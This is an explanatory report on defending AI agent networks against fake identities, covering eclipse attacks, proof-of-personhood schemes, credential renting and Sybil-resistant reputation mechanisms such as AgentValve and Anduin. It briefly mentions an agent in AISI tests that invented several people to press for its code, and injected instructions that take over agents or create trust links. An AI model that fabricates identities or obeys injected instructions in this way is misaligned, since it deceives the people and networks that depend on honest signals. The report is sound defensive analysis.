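A hostile node can give a false answer at any step of a lookup. Suppose a share *f* of nodes is hostile, a lookup asks *h* nodes in turn, and one false answer makes it fail. If the hostile nodes are spread evenly, the lookup succeeds with probability (1 − *f*)^*h*. With *f* = 0.2 and *h* = 5, this is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the searcher tries eight independent paths, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.328)⁸, or about 96%. With half of the nodes hostile, a single path succeeds only about 3% of the time, and at least one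 of eight paths succeeds about 22% of the time. Trying several paths helps only if the searcher can recognise the right answer, for example by its signature.

S/Kademlia, a design that Baumgart and Mies published in 2007, sends each lookup along several separate paths and requires nodes to solve a puzzle for each identifier. But the paths all end at the same few nodes, the ones nearest to the key. An attacker who controls those nodes can hide the record from everyone, even with a tiny share of the whole network.

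In an eclipse attack, the attacker fills a victim's contact list with its own nodes until the victim communicates with nobody else. The victim then sees only the offers, ratings and warnings that the attacker lets through. Using separate paths through the network doesn't help, because every path begins with a hostile contact.

### Attacks on BitTorrent, Bitcoin and IPFS

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, stores each record on about eight nodes whose identifiers are close to the record's key. Its original rules let a node choose its own identifier, so an attacker could surround a key by choosing eight identifiers next to it. Wang and Kangasharju, in *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT* (2012), used decoy nodes to detect such attacks and estimated that the network contained about 300,000 fake nodes. BitTorrent's developers later published an extension that calculates most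 of the leading digits of an identifier from the node's internet address. Attackers then need suitable addresses, but the defence works fully only if all clients enforce it.

IPFS, a network for storing and sharing files, derives identifiers from public keys, so nobody can choose an identifier directly. But an attacker can keep generating keys until some of them produce suitable identifiers. IPFS stores each record with the 20 nearest nodes. If there are 20,000 honest nodes, about one random identifier in 20,000 will be nearer to a given record than every honest node is. To get 20 such identifiers, the attacker has to generate about 400,000 key pairs, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. It then has to run only 20 fake nodes.

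Sridhar and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2024). Their defence looks for keys with suspiciously many nodes nearby, then stores and searches for the record across a wider area that should include enough honest nodes. In their tests, it detected 99.6% of attacks and countered every attack it detected. Prünster and colleagues showed in *Total Eclipse of the Heart* (2022) that an attacker with modest resources could also isolate individual IPFS nodes. IPFS now limits how many contacts a node accepts from the same range of internet addresses.

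Instead of using a DHT, each Bitcoin node keeps lists of other nodes' addresses and connects to some of them. Heilman and colleagues, in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2015), filled these lists with addresses under their control and waited for the victim to restart. They calculated that 4,600 hijacked computers would have a more than 85% chance of isolating a victim, even in the attacker's worst case. Against their own live nodes, 400 were enough. Bitcoin's developers responded by enlarging the lists and making it harder for an attacker to push out old addresses. Later versions also reconnect to some of the same nodes after a restart.

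Many of these defences depend on internet addresses being scarce, so they rely on the kind of hidden authority that Douceur found in CFS. They are weaker against an attacker that rents servers from many providers. One IPv6 customer often receives an enormous number of addresses, which weakens these defences further unless they count whole blocks of addresses.

Most agent directories don't use a DHT, but AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service uses one to match skills with agents' records. Cisco started AGNTCY, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. ERC-8004 registration files can also be stored on IPFS. Zhang and colleagues propose building their agent network on libp2p, the networking software that IPFS uses, but passing requests from neighbour to neighbour. An attacker that controls all of an agent's neighbours could then block the agent's requests.

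Signatures limit the damage, because a hostile node can hide a signed agent card but can't alter it. An agent looking for a partner it already knows will at least notice that the record is missing. But if it is looking for any agent that can analyse a dataset, the hostile nodes can leave out every competitor without its noticing and return only the attacker's own agents, all with valid credentials.

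## Can every agent be tied to one human being?

Agents' credentials today prove control of a key, a domain or an account, and one person can obtain any number of those. A proof of personhood is meant to show that its holder is a human being who has not already received one, ideally without revealing the holder's identity. If every agent had to carry such a proof from its principal, an attacker who wanted 5,000 votes would need proofs from 5,000 people. Several proof-of-personhood schemes have run for years, so there is evidence of how they fail.

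### Where uniqueness comes from

A person can hold many keys but can be in only one place at a time. *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) builds on this with "pseudonym parties". Everyone who wants a credential goes to a hall, the organisers close the doors at a set time, and each person gets one anonymous token on the way out, without having to give a name. Halls in different cities must close their doors at the same moment, since otherwise someone could collect a token in one and drive to the next. The organisers of a hall could still hand out 1,200 tokens to 1,000 people, so each hall needs observers from elsewhere. Attending is also a burden, especially if the tokens expire and people have to keep coming back.

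Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019, replaces the hall with an online session. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), all members log in at the same time every one to three weeks and have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows a series of pictures in two different orders, and the member has to choose the order that tells a story. Other members make the puzzles from pairs of random words. From anecdotes, Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that only a few members can solve the puzzles for two accounts at once, and very few for three.

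Other schemes rely on members to vouch for one another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews these "subjective" approaches, which use people's judgement instead of an authority's signature. Proof of Humanity asks applicants for a video of themselves, a deposit and the endorsement of an existing member, then gives others time to challenge the entry. In BrightID, people confirm that they have met, often on a video call, and software analyses the web of connections. Even honest members can let a duplicate through, because someone with friends at work and other friends at a chess club can ask each group to vouch for a different account, and neither group will notice.

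World, formerly Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's faces and irises with a scanner called the Orb. In Blockworks' *Proving 'Humanness' Is No Easy Task on the Internet*, Alex Blania, another co-founder, says that a neural network in the Orb turns the image into a numerical code, and that only this signed code leaves the device. World then checks that the person has not registered before and issues a World ID.

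A scheme can also use state documents. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (Cerezo Sánchez, 2019) proposes this for national identity cards and electronic passports. A passport's chip contains data signed by the state, and a phone can prove that it has read a valid chip without revealing the data. The network then doesn't have to look for duplicates itself, but the scheme excludes the roughly 850 million people without official identification.

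| Source of uniqueness | How one person might get two credentials | Who could create credentials for people who don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gatherings | Reaching a second hall before its doors close | The organisers of a hall |
| Simultaneous puzzles | Solving two sets within two minutes | Anyone with software that solves the puzzles |
| Vouching | Asking separate groups of friends | A group of colluding members |
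| Iris scans | A second scan that fails to match the first | Anyone who can fool a scanner or steal its signing key |
| State documents | A second nationality | Any participating state |

### One pseudonym per service

A number called a nullifier gives each service its own code for a person, so that companies can't combine their records. In the usual design, H is a hash function, and the credential works as follows:

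1. The person's phone picks a random secret *s* and calculates *c* = H(*s*).
2. The issuer checks that the person is new and adds *c* to a public list. It never sees *s*.
3. To join a service *v*, the phone calculates the nullifier *n* = H(*s*, *v*). It sends *n* with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the phone knows a secret *s* for which H(*s*) is on the list and H(*s*, *v*) equals *n*.
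4. The service checks the proof and looks for *n* among the nullifiers it has already accepted. If *n* is there, this person has joined before.

A person always has the same nullifier at the same service, so they can't join twice. Their nullifiers at two different services look like unrelated random numbers. The issuer may know the person's name and *c*, but cannot calculate *n* without *s*. World keeps its list in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Proving that an entry is in a list of a billion then takes only about 30 hashes.

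A service that wants to allow three accounts per person can use H(*s*, *v*, *i*) and require proof that *i* is 1, 2 or 3. Each person can then have at most three accounts, which will look unrelated to the service.

The secret has to be random. If the phone calculated nullifiers from the contents of a passport, the state that issued the passport could calculate them too, and use them to find the holder's account at every service. Anyone who obtains *s*, such as a thief or an abusive employer, can still do this. Nullifiers don't hide other traces, such as an internet address or a payment wallet.

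*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link a person's pseudonyms at different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Credentials should also expire or require regular checks, so that stolen or sold ones stop working. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which shares a founder with World, but the paper endorses no particular scheme.

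Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single worldwide issuer could decide who may take part in online life. But with several issuers, one person can hold a credential from each. If there are five issuers, and honest people use one credential each while dishonest people use all five, a network that works with up to a third of its identities faulty can tolerate only about one dishonest person in eleven.

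A person who loses the phone holding *s* needs a new credential with a new secret, and so gets a new nullifier at every service. A service that banned the old nullifier cannot tell that the new one belongs to the same person. Easy replacement would let people escape bans by pretending to have lost their phones, but making it hard may cut honest people off from services they depend on.

### Comparing a newcomer with a billion people

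A biometric scheme has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Let *p* be the false-match rate, the probability that scans of two different people match by mistake. If *N* people are enrolled and the comparisons are independent, an honest newcomer avoids a false match with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The scheme therefore wrongly refuses the newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*pN*).

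Once a scheme has enrolled a billion people, a false-match rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) would make it refuse 63% of honest newcomers. A rate of 10⁻¹² cuts this to 0.1%, but the scheme would still turn away about half a million honest people while enrolling its first billion.

Real systems come close to the better of these rates. In *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* (2006), John Daugman compared all 200 billion pairs of 632,500 iris images from the United Arab Emirates. The error rate depended on how similar two images had to be to count as a match. A strict setting produced one false match in about 200 billion comparisons. At that rate, a scheme with a billion members would refuse 0.5% of newcomers. A slightly looser setting produced about one in 13 billion, which would raise refusals to 7.4%.

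India's identity programme, Aadhaar, uses ten fingerprints and both irises. Its operator reported in 2012 that with 84 million people enrolled, the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers as duplicates. This implies a false-match rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹² per comparison. If nothing else changed, the system would wrongly flag about 0.7% of newcomers with a billion people enrolled. It also missed 0.035% of real duplicates.

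Stricter matching reduces wrongful refusals but lets more duplicates through. Staff can review disputed cases by hand if the scheme keeps photographs or names, but they have much less evidence if it discards them to protect privacy. At present, false matches are a minor problem for World. With 18 million people enrolled, roughly its current size, Daugman's strict setting would block about one honest newcomer in 11,000.

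### The people behind Idena's accounts

Idena's puzzles kept bots out during the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, from August 2019 to May 2022. But operators whom they call puppeteers recruited real people to solve the puzzles, held the private keys to those people's accounts and collected the rewards. In December 2020 a puppeteer in Russia told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people. Another, in Indonesia, had over 1,400 paid accounts.

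In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts openly join pools. A pool's operator could run its members' accounts without their private keys, so members had little reason to hand the keys over. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, and found signs in every one that the operator held the keys anyway. For example, accounts in the same pool made transactions at the same moment or one after another, and passed on coins they had earned before joining. Some pools also sent money to each other, and if those are counted as having the same operator, the 31 pools had 23 operators.

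By May 2022 these 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them held 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The share of accounts outside any pool had fallen from 62% to 27% in less than a year.

The business was profitable because rewards were high compared with local wages. The median reward was $14 for a session of about 15 minutes. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, or about 18 and 55 cents for 15 minutes. At those rates, hiring 5,000 people for one session would cost between $900 and $2,725, plus the cost of finding them. That is far less than the $20,000 the attacker in the earlier example hoped to earn. What the operators actually paid is unknown. One operator in Egypt posted a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether he paid them.

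The blockchain records who moved the coins but not what the members had agreed to. Some may have knowingly left everything to an operator they trusted. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this was common, since they found almost no advertising for such services and few complaints about them. That evidence is indirect, so the claim that members didn't understand the arrangement is weaker than the finding that operators held the keys. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its coins, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. For anyone counting opinions, it makes no difference whether the members were willing, because 23 operators could speak for 40% of the accounts either way.

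Idena gave each pool only one vote, so pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. But this worked only because operators declared their pools to save the cost of running a separate program for each account. Accounts that left a pool got their votes back after three sessions, so an operator who cared more about votes than money could have kept the accounts out of a pool.

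Idena's puzzles probably no longer keep machines out. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (2025), Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer tested AI models on them. The best single model solved about 78%, and a combination of 15 models solved about 85%, compared with about 95% for people. If passing took at least five correct answers out of six, the combination would pass 78% of the time and a person 97%. Models have improved a lot since then, so an operator may no longer need to hire people to solve the puzzles.

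### Why a credential can't show who controls it

Idena made buying an account outright risky. It locked a fifth of each account's rewards, and withdrawing the locked coins destroyed the account's status as a verified human. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's money, withdraw the coins and leave the buyer with nothing. Attackers could avoid this risk by renting people instead of buying their accounts.

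World IDs have been for sale too. The news site The Block reported in May 2023 that buyers in China were paying $30 or less for credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. In September 2024 Singapore's government said police were investigating seven people suspected of trading in World accounts or tokens. At $30 each, 5,000 credentials would cost $150,000, but the buyer could use them for many attacks.

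Better cryptography cannot stop the holder of a credential from letting someone else use it, because a remote service receives only messages. The holder can send whatever message a buyer dictates, or give the buyer the secret. Keeping the secret in a chip that never releases it prevents copying, but the holder can still lend out the phone. A live face check shows that the right person is present but not whose instructions they are following, so it would not have caught Idena's hired members, who attended every session.

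Frequent checks do raise the price, since the buyer has to bring the person back each time. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) describes World's service for Zoom calls, which compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with frames from the video. One check lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend this to 30 days. The gap between checks matters more for an autonomous agent, because it is meant to work while its principal is doing something else.

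The incentive to buy credentials also grows with their value. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use one credential without limit. They would cap the number of accounts per credential, which forces a buyer to find more people. An attack then costs roughly the number of people needed multiplied by the price of renting one person's credential.

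### How many people have a credential?

An agent network that required a credential from World, Proof of Humanity or Idena today would exclude almost everyone. World had verified nearly 18 million people with the Orb by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider's coverage. That is three times as many as in July 2024, but less than 2% of the company's goal of one billion and about 0.2% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, and that it has agreed integrations with companies including Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify. Its rivals have been far smaller. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena peaked at 15,778 accounts the same year.

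Regulators have restricted World in several countries. Spain and Portugal ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning people there and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Indonesia suspended the project, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. The Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025. Adler and colleagues mention that some authorities have lifted earlier restrictions, so not all of these orders still apply.

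The Kenyan and Philippine decisions both held that people's consent to World's scan was invalid because World gave them its cryptocurrency for agreeing. Payment also creates a security problem, because it attracts people who want the money but have no use for the credential, and they are the most likely to sell it.

### Lending a credential to an agent

Many proposals for delegation, including *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, connect an agent to a user without limiting how many users one person can be. World's AgentKit adds that limit. World released a test version in March 2026 that works with the payment protocol x402, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports. The documentation of Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, explains the procedure:

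1. A person gets a World ID from an Orb.
2. The person registers the agent's wallet once in AgentBook, a smart contract that links wallets to verified humans.
3. The agent signs a message with the wallet's key when it asks a service for access.
4. The service looks up the wallet and counts the request towards that person's quota.

According to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, a service can, for example, give each human three free uses, however many agents they have.

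World tested this by offering 500 hats, one per verified human. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI agents*, agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and running more agents didn't get anyone a second hat. The trial shows that the software can enforce a quota, but it is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because few people would hire others just to get more hats.

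AgentKit also gives up some of the credential's privacy. A wallet has the same address everywhere, so two services can tell when they are dealing with the same agent. Registration also happens only once, so anyone who later obtains the wallet's key can use the original owner's quota.

Other systems for tying agents to people are at an earlier stage or have a different aim. China's national system verifies the person behind each agent but may not let a business see which agents share a principal. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theoretical basis for credentials that prove someone is a real and unique human and can also include facts such as age.

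### What a quota per human achieves

A quota makes each extra vote as expensive as hiring a person, when it would otherwise take only a fraction of a second of computing. It also makes bans harder to evade. Adler and colleagues suggest that a service could suspend a principal who fails to deal with harm done by their agent, and that person could not simply return under a new key. If the project in AISI's tests had required credentials, the agent that invented several people to press for its code would have needed one for each of them.

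The quota on each person affects how much of the vote an attacker can control. Suppose that 10,000 honest people run 12,000 agents, and a network gives each agent one vote but limits each person to five agents. An attacker who hires 1,000 people can then run 5,000 agents and cast 29% of the votes. If the network instead gives each person one vote, however many agents they run, the attacker's share falls to 9%.

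A quota doesn't ensure quality or honesty. A real person can have a badly made agent, and a supplier can still use its one rating to praise itself. About 99.8% of people have no World ID, so the lack of a credential is almost no reason to distrust an agent. Adler and colleagues expect it to arouse suspicion because trustworthy principals have good reason to get a credential, but that can't work while so few people have one.

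A quota per human works poorly for companies. The retailer with 200 purchasing agents can't be verified by an iris scan, because it isn't a person. If one employee lends it a credential, the agents count as one customer, as they should. But the quota doesn't stop an employer with 10,000 staff from asking each of them to register an agent, which would give it 10,000 votes, all from real and distinct people. World already offers to place Orbs in its clients' offices to enrol their employees. To count companies, a network has to identify them in some other way.

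A more basic doubt is whether personhood can pass to software at all. Counting people makes sense because each has one body, limited time and a mind of their own. An agent shares none of these limits. Its owner can run a thousand copies with the same key and may never read what they write. On this view, a "human-backed" label misleadingly suggests human judgement where there may be none.

The reply is that a network only needs to limit how much influence each principal can have through agents, not treat each agent as a person. It doesn't matter how unlike a human the thousand copies are, provided they share one quota. This is a good answer for free trials, scarce goods and votes, where the aim is to divide something equally among people. It is weaker where the network needs independent evidence, since many people's agents may run on the same model, and it fails if an injected instruction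 takes over those agents.

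## Can reputation be built that fake identities cannot inflate?

Almost no agent carries a proof of personhood today, so an open network will contain fake identities for some time. A reputation system must therefore prevent members from escaping a bad reputation by registering again, and from inflating their reputation with praise from fake identities they control.

### The price of a fresh start

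When pseudonyms are free, members have to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much honest members lose as a result. In their model, members meet in random pairs each round, and each cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's full record, but anyone can take a new name for free.

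If names are permanent, members can refuse to cooperate with whoever cheated in the last round, so full cooperation is stable. If names are free, the best stable arrangement puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Newcomers cooperate, but an established member who meets one cheats the newcomer with probability *q*.

To see how large *q* must be, suppose that an established member cheats another and then takes a new name. It gains 1 immediately. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next round, where it loses 2*q*(1 − α) on average because established members may cheat it, and *qα* because it can no longer cheat newcomers itself. Together these come to *q*(2 − α), so the dues deter cheating if

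*q*(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

At the smallest *q* that satisfies this, the average member loses α/(2 − α) per round compared with full cooperation. If a tenth of the members leave each round, established members have to cheat in 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the network loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. If a quarter leave, the figures are 76% and 14%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large network whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than making newcomers accept worse treatment until they have earned a reputation. For example, if everyone stopped cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, the threat would deter cheats, but one mistake would end all cooperation. Real markets have also treated newcomers worse. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and when strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without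 a reputation had to send a card first.

Agents can come and go much faster than card traders. Once more than about 38% of members leave each round, *q* would have to be greater than 1, so no dues of this kind can deter cheating. An agent that exists for a single job has no future dealings to lose, so its reputation has to belong to something that lasts, such as a permanent pseudonym held by its principal.

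### Why a single public score fails

Permanent names wouldn't stop a member from using fake identities to praise itself. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can prevent this unless it gives everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom, not on who the members are.

An attacker can defeat any symmetric reputation rule by copying the network. Suppose a network has 1,000 members, and agent U has the best score. The attacker registers 1,000 fakes, one for each real member, and has them rate one another exactly as the real members did. The network now consists of two identical halves, and a symmetric rule gives the fake U the same score as the real one. If the attacker makes 99 copies of the network, it controls 99 of the 100 identities tied for first place.

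This explains why a better scoring formula alone could not stop fake identities from inflating ERC-8004's public ratings. Copying all 122,798 ratings that Xiong and colleagues found on Base would cost about $330 in rating fees. Giving older ratings more weight would penalise honest newcomers, and a patient attacker could still copy each new rating as it appeared.

Cheng and Friedman's positive result is that rules that compute scores from one member's viewpoint, using paths or flows, can be Sybil-proof under certain conditions. Roughly, making a path longer must never raise its value, and splitting it into several must add no value. If an agent trusts only those it can reach through a chain of members starting from itself, a copied network gets no score, because no chain leads there. The drawback is that an agent no longer has a single reputation, because its score depends on which member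 computes it.

Their definition of Sybil-proof considers each fake's score separately, but an attacker may profit from many fakes with decent scores. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore add up the scores of all an attacker's identities. Suppose an attacker does 10 hours of work for an honest agent, then creates 100 fakes that each claim to have done 10 hours of work for the attacker. Under a rule based on maximum flow, each fake gets a score of 10. None exceeds the attacker's own score, so the rule counts as Sybil-proof under the older definition. But if the honest agent works for anyone with a score of at least 5, it will work for all 100 fakes.

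Stannat and colleagues call an attack "strongly beneficial" if its profit can grow without limit relative to its cost. They list properties that together rule this out. Most importantly, fakes attached side by side to one member must not have a higher total score than the first would have alone. The total score of a chain of fakes must also stay finite however long the chain becomes. Many rules based on random walks have these properties, including PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

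This also lowers the scores of honest members. If ten honest agents have all worked only for the same client, they have to share the score that one of them would have received alone. The guarantee is also loose, since a rule that lets attackers take out 1,000 times what they put in still satisfies it. And limiting scores doesn't always limit the work that attackers receive. Stannat and colleagues note that personalised PageRank, whose scores cannot exceed 1, still lets an attacker obtain unlimited work by adding one fake identity and creating heavy links in both directions between itself and the fake.

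### Looking for fakes in a graph of trust

Another line of research used the viewpoint idea to detect fakes. It modeled a network as a graph whose links represent trust relationships, such as friendships. An attacker can create any number of fakes and links among them, but must gain an honest member's trust to get an attack edge, which is a link from that member to an identity the attacker controls. If attack edges are rare, they form a bottleneck between the honest members and the fakes.

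SybilGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in 2006, uses random routes to look for this bottleneck. Each member randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing links and keeps the pairing fixed. A member accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. In a well-connected network, long routes from two honest members almost always cross, while a fake's route has to pass through an attack edge to reach the honest part. Because the pairings are fixed, all routes that enter the honest part through the same attack edge follow the same path from there, however many fakes are behind it.

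In a network of a million members, SybilGuard accepts about 2,000 fakes per attack edge. SybilLimit, a 2008 successor that uses many shorter routes, cuts this to about 10. With 100 attack edges, the totals would be about 200,000 and 1,000. The number of fakes SybilLimit accepts per attack edge grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

SybilRank, from 2012, starts from members whom the operator has checked and spreads trust outward for a limited number of steps. It then ranks all members by their trust divided by their number of links. Staff at Tuenti, a Spanish social network, found that about 90% of the 200,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported.

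All three methods assume that the honest members form one well-connected region. Viswanath, Post and colleagues showed in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010) that such schemes in effect find the community around a trusted member. Honest people with few links to that community, such as those in another town, look just like fakes. An attacker who knows where the trusted member is in the network can also try to form links nearby. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured real social networks in the same year and found that random walks often needed many more steps to spread through them than the defences had assumed. Alvisi and colleagues concluded in *SoK: The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks* (2013) that a defence should give each member a list of nearby members it can reasonably trust, rather than try to classify the entire network.

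Agent networks are much further from meeting the assumption. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the payment protocol AgentValve, built a graph from six months of payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum. Its 1,055 owners fell into 137 separate groups, the largest with 213 members. Only 1.8% of pairs had any chain of payments leading from one to the other, so a method like SybilGuard would reject nearly every honest member. Attack edges may also be easier to create than on a social network, because an agent can link to a stranger in seconds, and an injected instruction may cause it to do so.

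### Limiting the damage instead

Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues distinguish Sybil detection from Sybil tolerance in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (2012). A detection scheme uses only the social graph to decide which identities are fake. A tolerant system uses the graph and the history of transactions to limit what an attacker can gain from all its identities together, without deciding which ones are fake. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse apply Sybil tolerance to reputation in *MeritRank* (2022) because they see a trade-off between working for many purposes, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybils.

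The usual tool is maximum flow. Suppose honest agents A and C each trust an attacker for up to $10, and A trusts C for $50. The attacker has 10,000 fake identities that trust one another for $1,000 each. If A wants to pay one of the fakes $15, the payment can draw on $10 of trust through A's own link to the attacker and $5 through C. That leaves $5 of trust for further payments to any of the fakes by A, C or anyone else who relies on them. If every payment is fraudulent, the honest agents lose $20 in total.

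The limit follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem. The most that can flow from one part of a network to another equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate them. Here, removing the two attack edges separates the honest agents from the fakes, so the flow can't exceed those edges' total capacity of 20. Adding more fakes, or more trust among them, wouldn't raise that limit because it wouldn't add capacity to the attack edges. Earlier systems used this principle against unwanted messages (Ostra), vote manipulation (SumUp) and fraud in online marketplaces (Bazaar).

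### AgentValve

AgentValve applies the principle to payments between agents. A buyer's software first looks for one or more chains of trust to the seller that can together support the price. A smart contract checks them, makes the payment and reserves the same amount of trust on every link. The reservation prevents two buyers from relying on the same $10 at once. The buyer's feedback then decides what happens to it:

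- After positive feedback, the contract releases the trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the price paid.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it releases the trust and adds nothing.
- After negative feedback, it permanently deletes the reserved trust on every link of the route.

At any moment, the possible loss on open payments and any further payments the contract would accept cannot exceed the total trust that honest agents extend to the attacker's identities.

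But an attacker can also pose as a buyer and give negative feedback on good work to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in a route at *H*. The attacker's route must include at least one link from its own identities to an honest agent, and the attacker can get such a link only by paying honest agents. Each dollar paid can therefore destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With *H* = 6, an attacker that pays honest agents $10 can destroy up to $50 of trust. Zhang and colleagues add that a stricter count of the attacker's payments lowers the factor to *H* − 2 for any *H* above 2.

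To test the first limit, they marked five regions of their Ethereum graph as hostile and attached up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The possible loss stayed the same, but under two simple rules that counted positive ratings or added up reported sales, it grew 10,000-fold. They had set these two rules to allow a fixed amount per identity, so the result illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence of how real attackers would behave.

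Ethereum fees make AgentValve impractical for a typical payment between agents, which is about one cent. A payment over a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, and one over eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56. Feedback costs extra. AgentValve is better suited to larger purchases, or to a blockchain with much lower fees. Direct links should be common once a market is established, since 87% of the payments in the Ethereum data went to someone the payer had paid before.

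The trust graph is also still too sparse. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between pairs connected by some chain of trust. In 44 cases, the chains could not carry the amount, however long they were allowed to be. Even with generous limits on the routes, only 50 payments succeeded. The test was favourable because the researchers treated every past payment as if the buyer had been satisfied. On dense artificial graphs, nearly all payments went through.

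The $20 limit in the example applies to losses at any one moment, not over a year. An attacker can do $100 of honest work, gain $100 of new trust and then commit a larger fraud. If buyers don't notice a fraud until after the feedback deadline, the contract releases the trust and the attacker can use it again, so ten undetected rounds of $20 would cost honest agents $200. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to check but ties up trust for longer. A hostile buyer can exploit this by repeatedly reserving a route and leaving no feedback, which blocks honest buyers who need the same links.

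### Payments as a record of trust

AgentValve depends on honest reports from buyers about what they received, and few agents leave feedback. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses past payments instead. Its data come from x402, which builds payment into an ordinary web request. An agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast, and the server replies with a price and the web code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount and repeats the request. A third party called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and usually pays the transaction fee. The money is normally USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

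Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million and involved 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers. Anduin turns them into a graph that links each buyer to the providers it has paid. To rate a provider that is unfamiliar to a buyer, it looks for other buyers who have paid both that provider and at least one the buyer has already paid.

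For example, suppose a buyer has spent $4 at a translation service. One of the service's other customers has spent $8 there and $8 at a new provider, and another has spent $1 at each. Anduin has three ways of combining this evidence:

- The maximum-flow rule lets both customers draw on the buyer's $4 between them, so the new provider scores 4.
- The summation rule lets each customer draw on the $4 separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a score of 5.
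- The amplified rule multiplies the $4 by the number of such customers and lets them share the result. The first customer can then carry the full $8, so the score is 8.

Paying the attacker's own provider costs a fake customer almost nothing, because the money returns to the attacker. But the fake customer counts only if it has also paid the translation service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, the attacker's score cannot exceed what the attacker has spent at providers the buyer already uses, however many fake customers it has.

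The rules were tested on 813 buyers who soon afterwards paid an established provider for the first time. The table shows how often each rule ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given place in all 813 buyers' rankings. Together these buyers had spent $41,331 in 90 days.

| Rule | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
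|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

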